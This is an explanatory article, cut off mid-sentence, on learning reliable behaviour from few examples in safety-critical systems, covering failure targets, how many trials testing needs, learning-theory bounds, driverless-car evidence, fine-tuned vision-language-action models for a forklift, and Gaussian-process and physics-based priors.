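# Learning reliable behaviour from very few examples in safety-critical systems

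## The problem: few examples and costly errors

Few-shot learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from a few examples, often between one and fifty, whereas conventional methods use thousands or millions. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage, such as a car's automatic brakes or the equipment that warns a control tower of a collision on the runway. Engineers want few-shot learning in such systems because large collections of examples do not exist for many of the tasks. The same shortage makes it hard to check whether a system has learned its task, and this is much of what makes the subject difficult.

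### Basic terms

The "few" in few-shot learning refers only to the examples of the new task. For example, the classifier in *Few-shot learning for the classification of intestinal tuberculosis and Crohn's disease* separates two bowel diseases that look alike through an endoscope. It is a "2-way, 3-shot" system, which means it has two classes and three labelled images of each. Three images would be far too few to train a network from scratch, so the classifier relies on metric learning, in which a network first learns a general measure of similarity from other images. A new image then takes the label of the class whose examples are most similar to it.

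A learner's prior knowledge, or prior, is whatever it brings to the examples. In the endoscopy case, the prior is the measure of similarity. A structured prior is one written down as an equation, a symmetry or a rule. Examples include the rule that no aircraft may stand on a runway where another is landing, and the equation by which braking distance grows with the square of speed. An engineer can read and dispute such a statement much more easily than the parameters of a pre-trained network.

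A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or planners. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for simulated robot arms and a simulated forklift. A planner orders the steps (insert the forks, load the pallet, unload it), and neural networks trained for the individual skills carry out those steps.

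In a machine that moves, the thing learned is usually a policy, a function from what the system observes to what it does. A policy can come from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task done correctly. Lorang and colleagues write the general aim of such training as making this quantity small:

L(π) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖π(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here sₜ is the situation at time step t, aₜ is the action the expert took in it, π(sₜ) is the action the policy would take, and T is the length of the demonstration. The quantity is small when the policy copies the expert closely. The formula does not measure harm, so a steering error of a given size counts the same beside an empty shelf as beside a person. It also leaves out situations the expert never met.

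That last point matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the examples and those met in use. A forklift trained in daylight on bare wooden pallets faces distribution shift when the night crew brings it pallets wrapped in reflective film. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in the white paper *Safe AI* that a system's surroundings can also change after the design is finished, creating conditions the designers did not account for. Their running example is automatic emergency braking, where failing to detect a cyclist can be fatal. Braking hard for an object that is not there can also injure people, so the designers cannot make the system safe by having it brake whenever there is doubt.

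### Why examples are scarce

Serious failures are rare in industries that have worked on safety for a long time. In aviation, a runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is incorrectly on the protected area of a runway. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites a government audit that counted 1,758 incursions in the United States in fiscal year 2024, of which only nine fell into the two most serious of the four severity categories. A system learning from these serious incursions would have only nine examples from the whole country for that year.

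One might hope that the milder events, of which there are plenty, could stand in for the grave ones. The data give little support to this. Across 565 US airports, Kolomiiets found a rank correlation of −0.08 between how often incursions happen at an airport and how severe they tend to be, so frequency is a poor guide to severity. (The paper is a single-author preprint from a flight-data company, and 13.1% of the incursion records have no severity category. Its counts are firmer than its results on severity.)

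Collecting the missing examples can cause harm. It would be too dangerous to stage near-collisions between full airliners, or to drive a forklift at warehouse staff, to collect data. Learning by trial and error is dangerous for the same reason, because the errors happen in the real world. Researchers avoid this problem partly with demonstrations, which show only correct behaviour, and partly with simulators and scale models. Oishi and Ito (2026), in *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data*, used a 1/14-scale forklift to experiment safely. However, a small, light vehicle does not move like a full-sized one, and they leave the full-sized truck to later work.

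Harmless examples are also hard to obtain, because experts have to produce or label them. Medical genetics lacks accurately labelled data, which Duong, in *Perspectives on the Current and Future State of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes to the rarity of each disease and the small number of people trained to recognise it. In Oishi and Ito's experiment, operators drove the model forklift by joystick and pressed a button whenever the task moved to its next stage, so every minute of data required at least a minute of an operator's full attention.

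Patient data are often scarce. Europe counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people, and the small number of patients limits how many clinical records can exist, according to *Improving rare disease classification using imperfect knowledge graph*. Confidentiality also keeps many of those records inside the hospital that made them. Medical image datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than those in general computer vision, according to *Few-shot learning for inference in medical imaging with subspace feature representations*.

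Sites also differ, so examples from one are less useful at another. After adjusting for traffic volume and type, Kolomiiets estimated that an airport one standard deviation above the mean has 2.84 times the national rate of incursions. Warehouses differ in lighting, floor markings, pallet types and workers' habits. Developers can pool data from many sites, but the pooled data describe a typical site rather than the one where the machine will work.

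### Cases from medicine, aviation and robotics

SHEPHERD helps diagnose rare genetic diseases by ranking the genes that might explain a patient's symptoms (Zitnik Lab, Harvard Medical School, *Few shot learning for rare disease diagnosis*, 2025, announcing publication in npj Digital Medicine). The main test group was 465 real patients with 299 different diseases, and 83% of those diseases occurred in only one patient each. Ordinary deep learning would require thousands of diagnosed patients per disease. The developers made up for the missing data with a structured prior (a large graph of known links between genes, symptoms and diseases) and more than 40,000 simulated patients. For some tasks, they added real patients from two other groups.

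In aviation, *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) aims to learn explicit rules that describe dangerous configurations on a runway, such as one aircraft crossing while another lands. Records of routine traffic were abundant, but the dangerous examples came from reports of incidents and crashes, and the largest experiment used 300 of these. This is well above fifty, but the reports have to cover every way two aircraft can come into conflict on the ground, at airports with different layouts, and some of those ways appear in only a handful of reports.

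The robotics case is Oishi and Ito's model forklift, which takes a pallet off a truck and sets it down in a coloured zone that the operator names. They found no public data set of forklift driving. Their policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pre-trained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its pre-training data came mainly from robot arms, and they added 9.38 hours of simulated forklift driving and 58 real demonstrations totalling 0.8 hours. Lorang and colleagues needed fewer demonstrations, about 30 for loading and unloading a pallet with a forklift and as few as five for stacking blocks with a robot arm. However, they worked only in simulation and left tests on a real forklift to future work.

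"Few" means quite different things in the three fields. The model forklift had 58 complete performances of one task, while a typical disease in the SHEPHERD test group had one patient. In all three, the developers could not reasonably get more real examples and used prior knowledge to make up the difference.

### Examples to learn from and trials to test with

Developers need data both to train a system and to measure how often the finished system fails. They cannot use the same examples for both, because a system may reproduce its training examples without having learned the task. Having to divide the data hardly matters with a million examples, but it forces a difficult choice when there are only thirty.

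Test data can be very scarce, as the aviation case shows. Wang and colleagues tested their rules on 38 hand-annotated scenarios. Only 28 were real events, because few grave incursions have a detailed enough public record, and the team constructed the other ten. The test set was much smaller than the training set and took more expert work per item. In the SHEPHERD test group, the 465 patients together give a reasonable estimate of average performance across rare diseases. But a disease with one patient provides only a single success or failure, which is too little to determine how reliable the system is for that disease.

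Prior knowledge reduces the number of examples a system needs for learning by limiting the behaviours it has to choose between. If a policy can already recognise a pallet and steer towards an object, the demonstrations only have to show where the pallets go and how to approach them. Prior knowledge does not similarly reduce the number of trials needed for testing. Each trial shows one success or failure, which is equally strong evidence whether the system learned from fifty demonstrations or fifty thousand.

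Oishi and Ito gave each version of their forklift policy 18 real trials. The version trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in half of them. The version that first practised in simulation, and then learned from the same demonstrations, succeeded in all 18. This is a large improvement, but 18 trials are too few to show high reliability, because a system that failed once in every twenty attempts would pass 18 independent trials in a row about 40% of the time.

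Some kinds of prior knowledge can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If a mechanical governor caps a truck's speed, the developers do not need repeated trials to show that the learned policy keeps to the limit, although they do have to check the governor. Records from earlier sites may also count as evidence, provided someone can show that the new site resembles them in the respects that matter. Each reduction in testing needs its own justification, and learning from few examples does not provide one. A method that cuts the number of demonstrations from 500 to 30 may still require just as many trials.

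### A forklift in a warehouse

An automated forklift illustrates the difference. It carries pallets from a delivery bay to marked places on the floor of a warehouse where people walk. The example is invented and its figures are illustrative, but the forklift's equipment resembles a full-size version of Oishi and Ito's. Cameras on its left and right sides supply images, and other sensors measure its speed, rate of turn and fork height. An operator names the destination in an ordinary sentence. From these inputs, the policy sets the throttle, steering angle and fork height many times a second. An experienced driver teaches it the local task with five to fifty demonstrations, each moving one pallet from the bay to its marked place.

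Two kinds of failure matter most. The first is a misplaced pallet, where the forklift sets its load down outside the marked place. Someone then has to find and move the load, and the goods may be damaged. The second is contact between a person and the moving forklift or its load. A loaded forklift weighs several tonnes and can crush a person even at walking pace.

The demonstrations provide much more information about where pallets belong than about how to avoid people. Fifty demonstrations contain fifty correct placements but no contact with a person, and they may contain no people at all if the driver waited for the aisle to clear before recording. A trial period has the same bias. Staff will probably see enough misplaced pallets to count them, but contact with a person ought to be so rare that a few weeks without it prove little. The policy could therefore become good at placing pallets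 fairly quickly while its behaviour near people remained almost unknown.

For a machine such as the forklift, engineers first set a tolerable rate for each type of failure and work out how much evidence they need to show that the machine meets it. They then choose the prior knowledge to build in, which can come from a pre-trained model, from physics and symmetry, or from explicit rules and planners. Next they check whether the examples could teach the system the wrong lessons, limit what the learned part can do, and decide when the system should not act. They then test the system using few real trials. Finally, they write the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the forklift is safe enough for its stated use.

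## Setting a failure target and counting the evidence it demands

A failure rate is the probability that one use of a system, or one hour of use, ends in a defined failure. A failure target is the highest rate that the people responsible for the system will accept. They should set it before planning tests, because the number of trials needed depends on it.

### From harm to a target rate

A target depends on severity (how much harm a failure does) and on exposure (how often the system has the opportunity to fail). One simple way to combine them starts from the number of harmful outcomes a site will tolerate in a year and works back to a rate per use:

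p = T / (N × s)

Here T is the tolerable number of harmful outcomes per year, N is the number of uses per year, and s is the share of failures that lead to the harmful outcome.

Suppose the forklift makes 5,000 moves a year, about 20 each working day. Every misplaced pallet wastes someone's time, so s is 1. If the warehouse's managers will accept 50 misplaced pallets a year, roughly one a week, the target is 50/5,000, or at most 1 in 100 moves. Contact with a person varies more in severity. Suppose one contact in 20 causes a serious injury, and the managers will accept at most one serious injury in 40 years. Then T is 1/40, s is 1/20, and the target is at most 1 contact in 10,000 moves.

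The inputs to this simple arithmetic are judgements. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood traces the question of how safe a critical system must be to what people regard as acceptable. The required level of safety can also depend on the number of machines. A company running 100 such forklifts at the same rate would expect 50 contacts and two or three serious injuries a year, and would probably want a much stricter target.

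Some fields take their target from an existing record. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, compare driverless cars with human drivers in the United States, where there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. This benchmark changes over time; the death rate was 1.73 in 1994. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the usual requirement for computers that control aircraft and other life-critical equipment as a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. If a move takes ten minutes, the forklift's contact target is about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The target for an aircraft computer allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights is about six million times lower.

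### How many trials without a failure

If the truck fails in a fraction p of its moves, it gets through one move with probability 1 − p and through n independent moves with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that a truck failing exactly at the target rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean run. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Kalra and Paddock use the same formula for cars. For the forklift, it gives 299 failure-free moves for the placement target and 29,956 for the contact target. For small p, the required number of trials is close to 3/p, so a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials. At 20 moves a day, the placement test takes three weeks and the contact test nearly six years. This is one reason developers often rely partly on a run-time guard, a separate mechanism that checks each action, to protect people.

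The 95% confidence means that a truck that misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a truck that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the target. Trucks that meet the target can also fail. A truck that misplaces exactly 1 pallet in 100 meets it, but has a 95% chance of misplacing at least one pallet during the test and failing. To have a 90% chance of passing, a truck must misplace no more than about 1 pallet in 2,800. Testers can allow a few misplaced pallets if they run more trials.

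Solving the formula for the failure rate gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest rate that n trials without failure cannot rule out. Fifty moves without failure rule out only rates above about 5.8%, so the truck might still misplace one pallet in every 18. The 18 failure-free trials of Oishi and Ito's model forklift rule out only rates above about 15%. Someone who initially treated every failure rate as equally likely would, after fifty moves without failure, give only about even odds that the next fifty would also succeed.

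### How many examples to learn a rule

Learning theory has a closely related formula. Suppose the forklift must also learn which pallets to refuse. An engineer lists twenty possible warning signs, such as a cracked board or a leaning load, and each candidate rule specifies which of them are grounds for refusal. Each sign either counts or does not, so there are 2²⁰ candidates, about a million. An expert labels some pallets, and the learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. Assume that one of the candidates is correct, which guarantees that at least one will agree. To be confident at the level 1 − δ that the chosen rule errs on at most a fraction ε of future pallets, it is enough to have m labelled pallets, where

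m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

and |H| is the number of candidates. The reasoning behind it is short. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of pallets agrees with m independent labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ, and solving for m, gives the formula.

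With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the numbers come out as follows.

| Candidate rules | Examples due to the number of candidates | Examples due to the confidence required | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 1,386 | 300 | 1,686 |
| 100 | 461 | 300 | 761 |
| 1 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Structure reduces the part of the total that depends on the number of candidates. If the engineer knows enough about pallets to cut a million rules to 100, the learner needs fewer than half as many examples. With a single rule there is nothing left to learn, yet 300 examples remain. Taken literally, the assumption that one candidate is correct would make even these unnecessary, because the only candidate would have to be the right one. But the engineer who wrote the rule could be mistaken, and the 300 examples are the cost of checking. (The trial formula gave 299 for the same error rate. The extra one comes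 from replacing (1 − ε)ᵐ with the slightly larger e^(−εm).)

The proportions stay the same when the permitted error rate is lower. For ε = 0.0001, a million candidates need 168,587 examples and a single candidate needs 29,958. Perfect prior knowledge would save 82% of the examples, but the remaining test would still be as long as the forklift's contact test.

The bound lets developers use the same examples to choose a rule and to check it, though they normally have to keep test data separate. This requires the extra 1,386 examples because, with a million candidates, some bad rule may fit the labels by luck, and the learner needs enough labels to make this unlikely. A developer can avoid this requirement by choosing a rule with 50 examples, by any method, and then testing that one rule on 299 fresh ones.

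A learner can often choose a good rule from 50 examples because the bound covers the worst case. It holds for every possible distribution of pallets, even if the learner picks the worst of the rules that fit all the examples. It also adds up the bad rules' chances of fitting the examples as if each rule were only just bad enough to matter. Most wrong rules are much worse than that, so the examples eliminate them early. For example, a rule that errs on one pallet in five has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of fitting 50 labels.

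The bound can be very loose for neural networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000,000 settings, for which the formula requires about 2.2 billion examples. Such networks regularly learn from far fewer, because their training and prior knowledge make some settings far more likely than others. The 299 trials needed to check a finished truck cannot be reduced to a similar degree, however the truck learned.

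### What the counts assume

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent draws from the conditions of use. Consecutive forklift moves can easily violate this assumption. If the crew runs 299 moves as 30 batches of ten nearly identical ones, with the same pallet, route and light, the evidence may be worth little more than 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 9.5%.

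Distribution shift also breaks the assumption. Suppose the tests take place by day, but 5% of real moves involve pallets in reflective film at night, and the truck misplaces half of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 2.5%, more than twice the target, but the daytime tests could run for years without showing it. Staff behaviour can also change, since people who know a trial is under way may keep further from the truck than they will a month later.

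The formulas also assume that the system in use is the same one that was tested. Retraining the policy, replacing a camera, updating the software and gradual wear can each change the failure rate. Butler and Finelli assume a constant probability of failure per input, and note that without this assumption the tester would have to estimate a separate rate for each point in the mission.

A team also distorts the result if it repairs the truck after each failure, restarts the count and reports only the clean run. If the truck still fails once in 100 moves on average despite the repairs, the team has a better than even chance of recording 299 moves without a failure within 14 attempts.

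### Targets that testing cannot reach

Very strict targets require an impossible number of trials. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers running ten copies of such a system continuously would expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years.

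Butler and Finelli then examine two ways to get around the problem. The first is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the fall in the failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

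The other is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of the program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, the voted system fails about once in 100 million hours at one input a second. Without independence, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly.

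Slow systems that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a system makes one decision a day and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time in Butler and Finelli's calculation drops to 1.32 years. Testing a diagnostic program this way requires a new case with a known answer for every trial, and for rare diseases those cases do not exist.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. They consider testing, growth models, calculations from a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these sources supports stronger claims than any one of them alone, but still falls short of the strictest requirements. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that the immediate trigger for the 1993 paper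 was a requirement of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour or per cycle. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, even though it notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These arguments concern what testing can establish. A program may well be that reliable without anyone being able to show it by running it.

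Road deaths are common enough that the evidence required is less extreme, though still large. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. For reported injuries, the figure is 3.9 million miles. Both are lower bounds because they assume that no failure occurs. If the fleet's death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles.

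A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Kalra (2016), in the commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, observes that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks, and concludes that widespread deployment will be the true test. But a regulator would have to allow the fleet onto the roads before having the evidence.

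### What driverless fleets had shown by 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock set for deaths, but it does not complete their test, which also requires that no deaths occur. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one.

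Testers also have to decide beforehand which deaths count as failures. In August 2026, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car in Dallas struck a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Whether his death ends a failure-free run depends on whether the rules count every fatal crash or only those the vehicle could have prevented.

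The evidence is much stronger for injuries. In September 2026 Waymo reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse. Its cars had about three of these more serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. A difference this large can be detected in far fewer miles than the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example. Waymo did the analysis itself, but its methods have been peer-reviewed, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions independent analyses that support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

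The result applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, in cities without appreciable snowfall. The cars also do not always fail independently. *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* (Thubron, 2026) reports that clusters of Waymo cars stood motionless at intersections when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. Treating each stopped car as an independent failure would count the same weakness many times.

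The total also combines miles from many software releases. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and it relies on a separate safety review to approve each new release. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's record, but it gives less direct evidence about the current release. Pooling would be even harder for separately taught forklifts, since each site's demonstrations would produce a different policy.

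Waymo's school bus recall shows how a specific fault can persist despite good average performance. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the December 2025 recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. Cars that had stopped for a bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing, because the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus. NPR reports that the US road-safety regulator thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, given the miles already driven.

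In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant further improvements and had received no citations since March.

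## Starting from a pre-trained model, physics or symmetry

A learner needs fewer examples when it has fewer candidate functions to choose between. Engineers can narrow the candidates by starting from a network already trained on related tasks, by assuming that similar inputs give similar outputs, or by building in physical laws and symmetries. Any of these priors can be wrong, and some kinds of error are much easier to notice than others.

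### How a pre-trained model learns a new task

A VLA acquires its prior knowledge in stages. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, started with a three-billion-parameter network already trained on images and text from the internet, and added 300 million parameters for producing movements. They then trained the combined network on about 10,000 hours of their own robot recordings, which covered 68 tasks, and on a public collection from 22 robots. The resulting model takes in camera images, the robot's joint angles and an instruction. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into the next 50 movements, so the same scene can lead to different movements on different runs.

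Developers usually teach such a model a new task by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on demonstrations of that task. The model's parameters already produce reasonable grasping or steering, so the demonstrations only have to adjust them. But experts rarely make mistakes while recording, so their demonstrations seldom show how to recover from one. Black and colleagues argue that the large, mixed pre-training data teach recovery, while a smaller set of carefully chosen demonstrations teaches the model to do the task well.

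Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It freezes each large matrix of parameters W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. B can be 2,048 × 64 and A can be 64 × 2,048, so together they contain about 262,000 numbers, a sixteenth as many. A company with forklifts at many sites could keep one copy of the base model and a small correction for each site. However, a correction with few parameters can change a forklift's behaviour a great deal, so each site's version needs its own tests.

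A model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The developer supplies one or more demonstrations alongside the current camera image. This works only if the model learned to follow such examples during earlier training. *One-shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a VLA that takes its task information from a single video of a person, with no robot demonstrations and no further training. For the forklift, every site would have the same network but a different prompt, so a test with one demonstration would not show how the truck behaves with another.

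### The Toyota study

The strongest case for large-scale pre-training comes from the Toyota Research Institute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) studies large behaviour models, which are policies pre-trained on many robot tasks. The team pre-trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including 545 hours of their own covering 532 tasks. They then fine-tuned it on individual tasks and compared it with policies of the same design trained from scratch on each task. The robot was a pair of arms at a table, and its tasks ranged from moving a kiwi fruit to coring and slicing an apple.

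The team took unusual care to make the comparison fair. For each real trial, an operator arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the camera view. Every policy then ran from that same scene, in random order, and the operator did not know which one was running. Each policy had 50 real runs per task in each set of conditions, and usually 200 in simulation. Other staff checked about 27% of the real runs and found a discrepancy of 2.31% in the success results.

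The policy trained from scratch never completed one of the new tasks, setting a breakfast table. A model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations completed more of the steps, on average, than the policy trained from scratch on all the demonstrations. The study's published data, *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), list 229 demonstrations in total, so 15% is about 34. Overall, Barreiros and colleagues conclude that pre-training lets a policy reach the same performance with three to five times less data.

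Pre-training also made the policies more robust to distribution shift. In ordinary conditions, the fine-tuned model was statistically better than the from-scratch policy on three of 16 simulated tasks that had been part of the pre-training. When the lighting, textures and camera positions changed, it was statistically better on ten of them.

The study provides much less evidence about whether such a policy is reliable enough for safety-critical work. The team chose hard tasks, aiming for success rates of around 50% so that differences between policies would be visible. The forklift's placement target, by contrast, allows one failure in 100. Fifty runs also give an imprecise estimate. On the project page, Barreiros and colleagues say the resulting confidence interval is 20 to 30 percentage points wide. They warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

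The analysis also did not account for how much the results would vary between training runs with different random starts. After the trials, the team discovered that a software error had scaled some of the pre-training data wrongly. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the error made little difference in ordinary conditions, and that the corrected model did better under distribution shift. The pre-trained model did not consistently beat models trained from scratch until the team fine-tuned it.

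### Adapting VLAs with five to forty demonstrations

Nguyen, Diep and colleagues (2026), in *FOCA*, later tested how far the number of demonstrations can fall by fine-tuning several VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They also proposed a method, FOCA, to get more information from each demonstration. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model which movement followed each image. FOCA also trains it to predict what features the area around the gripper and the objects will have later in the same demonstration, so that it learns how the task will progress. The average success rates for π0 were as follows.

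| Demonstrations per task | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA | FOCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 43 | 94.6% | 94.2% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 89.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| About 5 | 77.6% | 78.2% | 85.3% |

LoRA saves computation, but here it needed about as many demonstrations as ordinary fine-tuning. FOCA with 20 demonstrations nearly matched ordinary fine-tuning with 43, and it reached 95.7% when the team added artificial videos of the tasks. With five demonstrations, it still failed about once in seven attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning failed about four times as often with five demonstrations as with 43. On the hardest group of tasks, its success rate fell from 90% to 59%.

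Results outside LIBERO were more mixed. On a real two-armed robot with limited data, FOCA raised the success rate for opening a bag from 20% to only 40%. The 26-percentage-point gain in the paper's results, from 58% to 84%, came from a simulated humanoid, although the abstract reports gains of up to 26 points on real robots.

*VGAS* (2026) also finds that fine-tuned VLAs can degrade sharply when examples are few. It notes that many VLAs carry out a whole sequence of movements with no built-in way to judge whether it is physically sound, so it scores several candidate sequences and chooses the best. The length of a sequence also matters for safety. The Toyota policies carried out 0.8 seconds of movement before computing a new plan, and a forklift at walking pace covers about 1.1 metres in that time.

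### The contents of a pre-trained prior

The main weakness of pre-trained models for safety is that nobody can state what their prior contains. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model trained on more than 20,000 hours of human video. An inspector would need nearly ten years to watch it all at 40 hours a week, and would still not know what the model had learned.

The Toyota study illustrates some of the practical difficulties. To test the policies on unfamiliar objects, the team chose items they believed were absent from the pre-training data, but they could not confirm this. Some of the outside recordings had no instructions, so the team labelled them "do something useful", and it is unclear what a robot learns from that label.

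Surprisingly, the fine-tuned model was much worse in simulation at turning a cup upside down than either the policy trained from scratch or the pre-trained model without fine-tuning. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. The problem disappeared when the team changed the lighting and other conditions. The team also found that idle moments at the start of some demonstrations made the robots slow to begin moving. Removing these moments helped the policies trained from scratch, but it made the pre-trained model more likely to carry out a task it had not been asked to do. In a forklift, this would be more dangerous than a failure to start, because the forklift could hit someone rather than just cause a delay.

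Large models do improve robustness, and engineers can test their behaviour without understanding every parameter. But an opaque prior gives engineers little help in choosing test scenes that might reveal a fault. More data reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, Lin, Arora and colleagues still regard gaps in the available robot data as a limit on how well large behaviour models generalise.

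### Smoothness and Gaussian processes

Smoothness is a much simpler prior, and engineers can write it down exactly. Suppose they want to know how the forklift's stopping distance varies with its load. They expect similar loads to give similar distances, so a measurement at 1,000 kg should help a lot in predicting the distance at 1,050 kg and less at 1,500 kg.

A Gaussian process turns this expectation into a probability distribution over functions. Let f(x) be the difference between the actual stopping distance at load x and the manufacturer's figure. Before any measurements, f(x) has mean zero, and the values at any set of loads have a joint normal distribution. A common choice for the covariance between the values at two loads is

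k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here σ² is the prior variance, which sets how large the differences tend to be. The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the relationship between two loads weakens as they move apart.

The engineers then measure the difference at n loads and collect the results in a list y. The prediction for a new load x, called the posterior, has this mean and variance:

m(x) = cᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

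v(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹c

K is the table of covariances between the measured loads, c lists the covariances between the new load and each measured one, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value minus the amount explained by the measurements. Far from every measurement, it returns to the prior value, so predictions are less certain where there is no data.

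Now suppose the prior variance is 1, with differences measured in units of 10 cm, and the true length-scale is 500 kg. The engineers take one noiseless measurement at 1,000 kg. At 1,500 kg, one length-scale away, the covariance with the measured value is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. The posterior variance there is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63, so most of the original uncertainty remains.

If the engineers assume a length-scale of 1,000 kg, twice the true value, the calculated variance at 1,500 kg is 1 − e^(−1/4) ≈ 0.22. The wrong length-scale also gives the measurement too much weight in the predicted mean, and the average squared error is actually about 0.71. The model is therefore overconfident, and its 95% interval would contain the true value only about 73% of the time.

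The measurement cannot reveal this mistake. The list y does not appear in the formula for the variance, so the model would be equally confident whatever the result. A single measurement is also equally probable under every length-scale, so it cannot help to choose between them. With eight independent pairs of measurements, each pair 500 kg apart, a standard statistical test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the error. Engineers usually estimate the length-scale from the data, but with only a handful of measurements the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

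Smoothness can also be the wrong assumption. If the tyres start to slip above a certain load, the stopping distance may jump at that load, but a Gaussian process fitted to measurements on either side will predict a gradual change. More measurements near the jump would expose the problem, but the engineers would need a reason to measure there.

Gaussian processes have long been used to learn from little data. PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) used one to learn how a machine responds to commands, and accounted for the model's uncertainty when improving the policy. This let it learn some control tasks in a few trials. Later methods also use this uncertainty to decide which untried actions are safe enough to explore.

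### Building in physical laws

Some networks obey a physical law whatever values their parameters take. A Hamiltonian neural network, for example, learns a single quantity, the energy H, as a function of position q and momentum p. It then calculates the motion from the slopes of that function:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate of change of energy along the predicted path is (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt). Substituting the two equations makes the terms cancel, so the energy stays constant. An ordinary network trained on a few recordings of a pendulum might predict swings that slowly grow. A Hamiltonian network cannot do this, apart from small numerical errors. The same guarantee makes it unsuitable for a braking forklift, which loses energy as heat, unless engineers add terms for the brakes and the motor.

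A physics-informed network uses a weaker constraint. Its training makes the following sum small:

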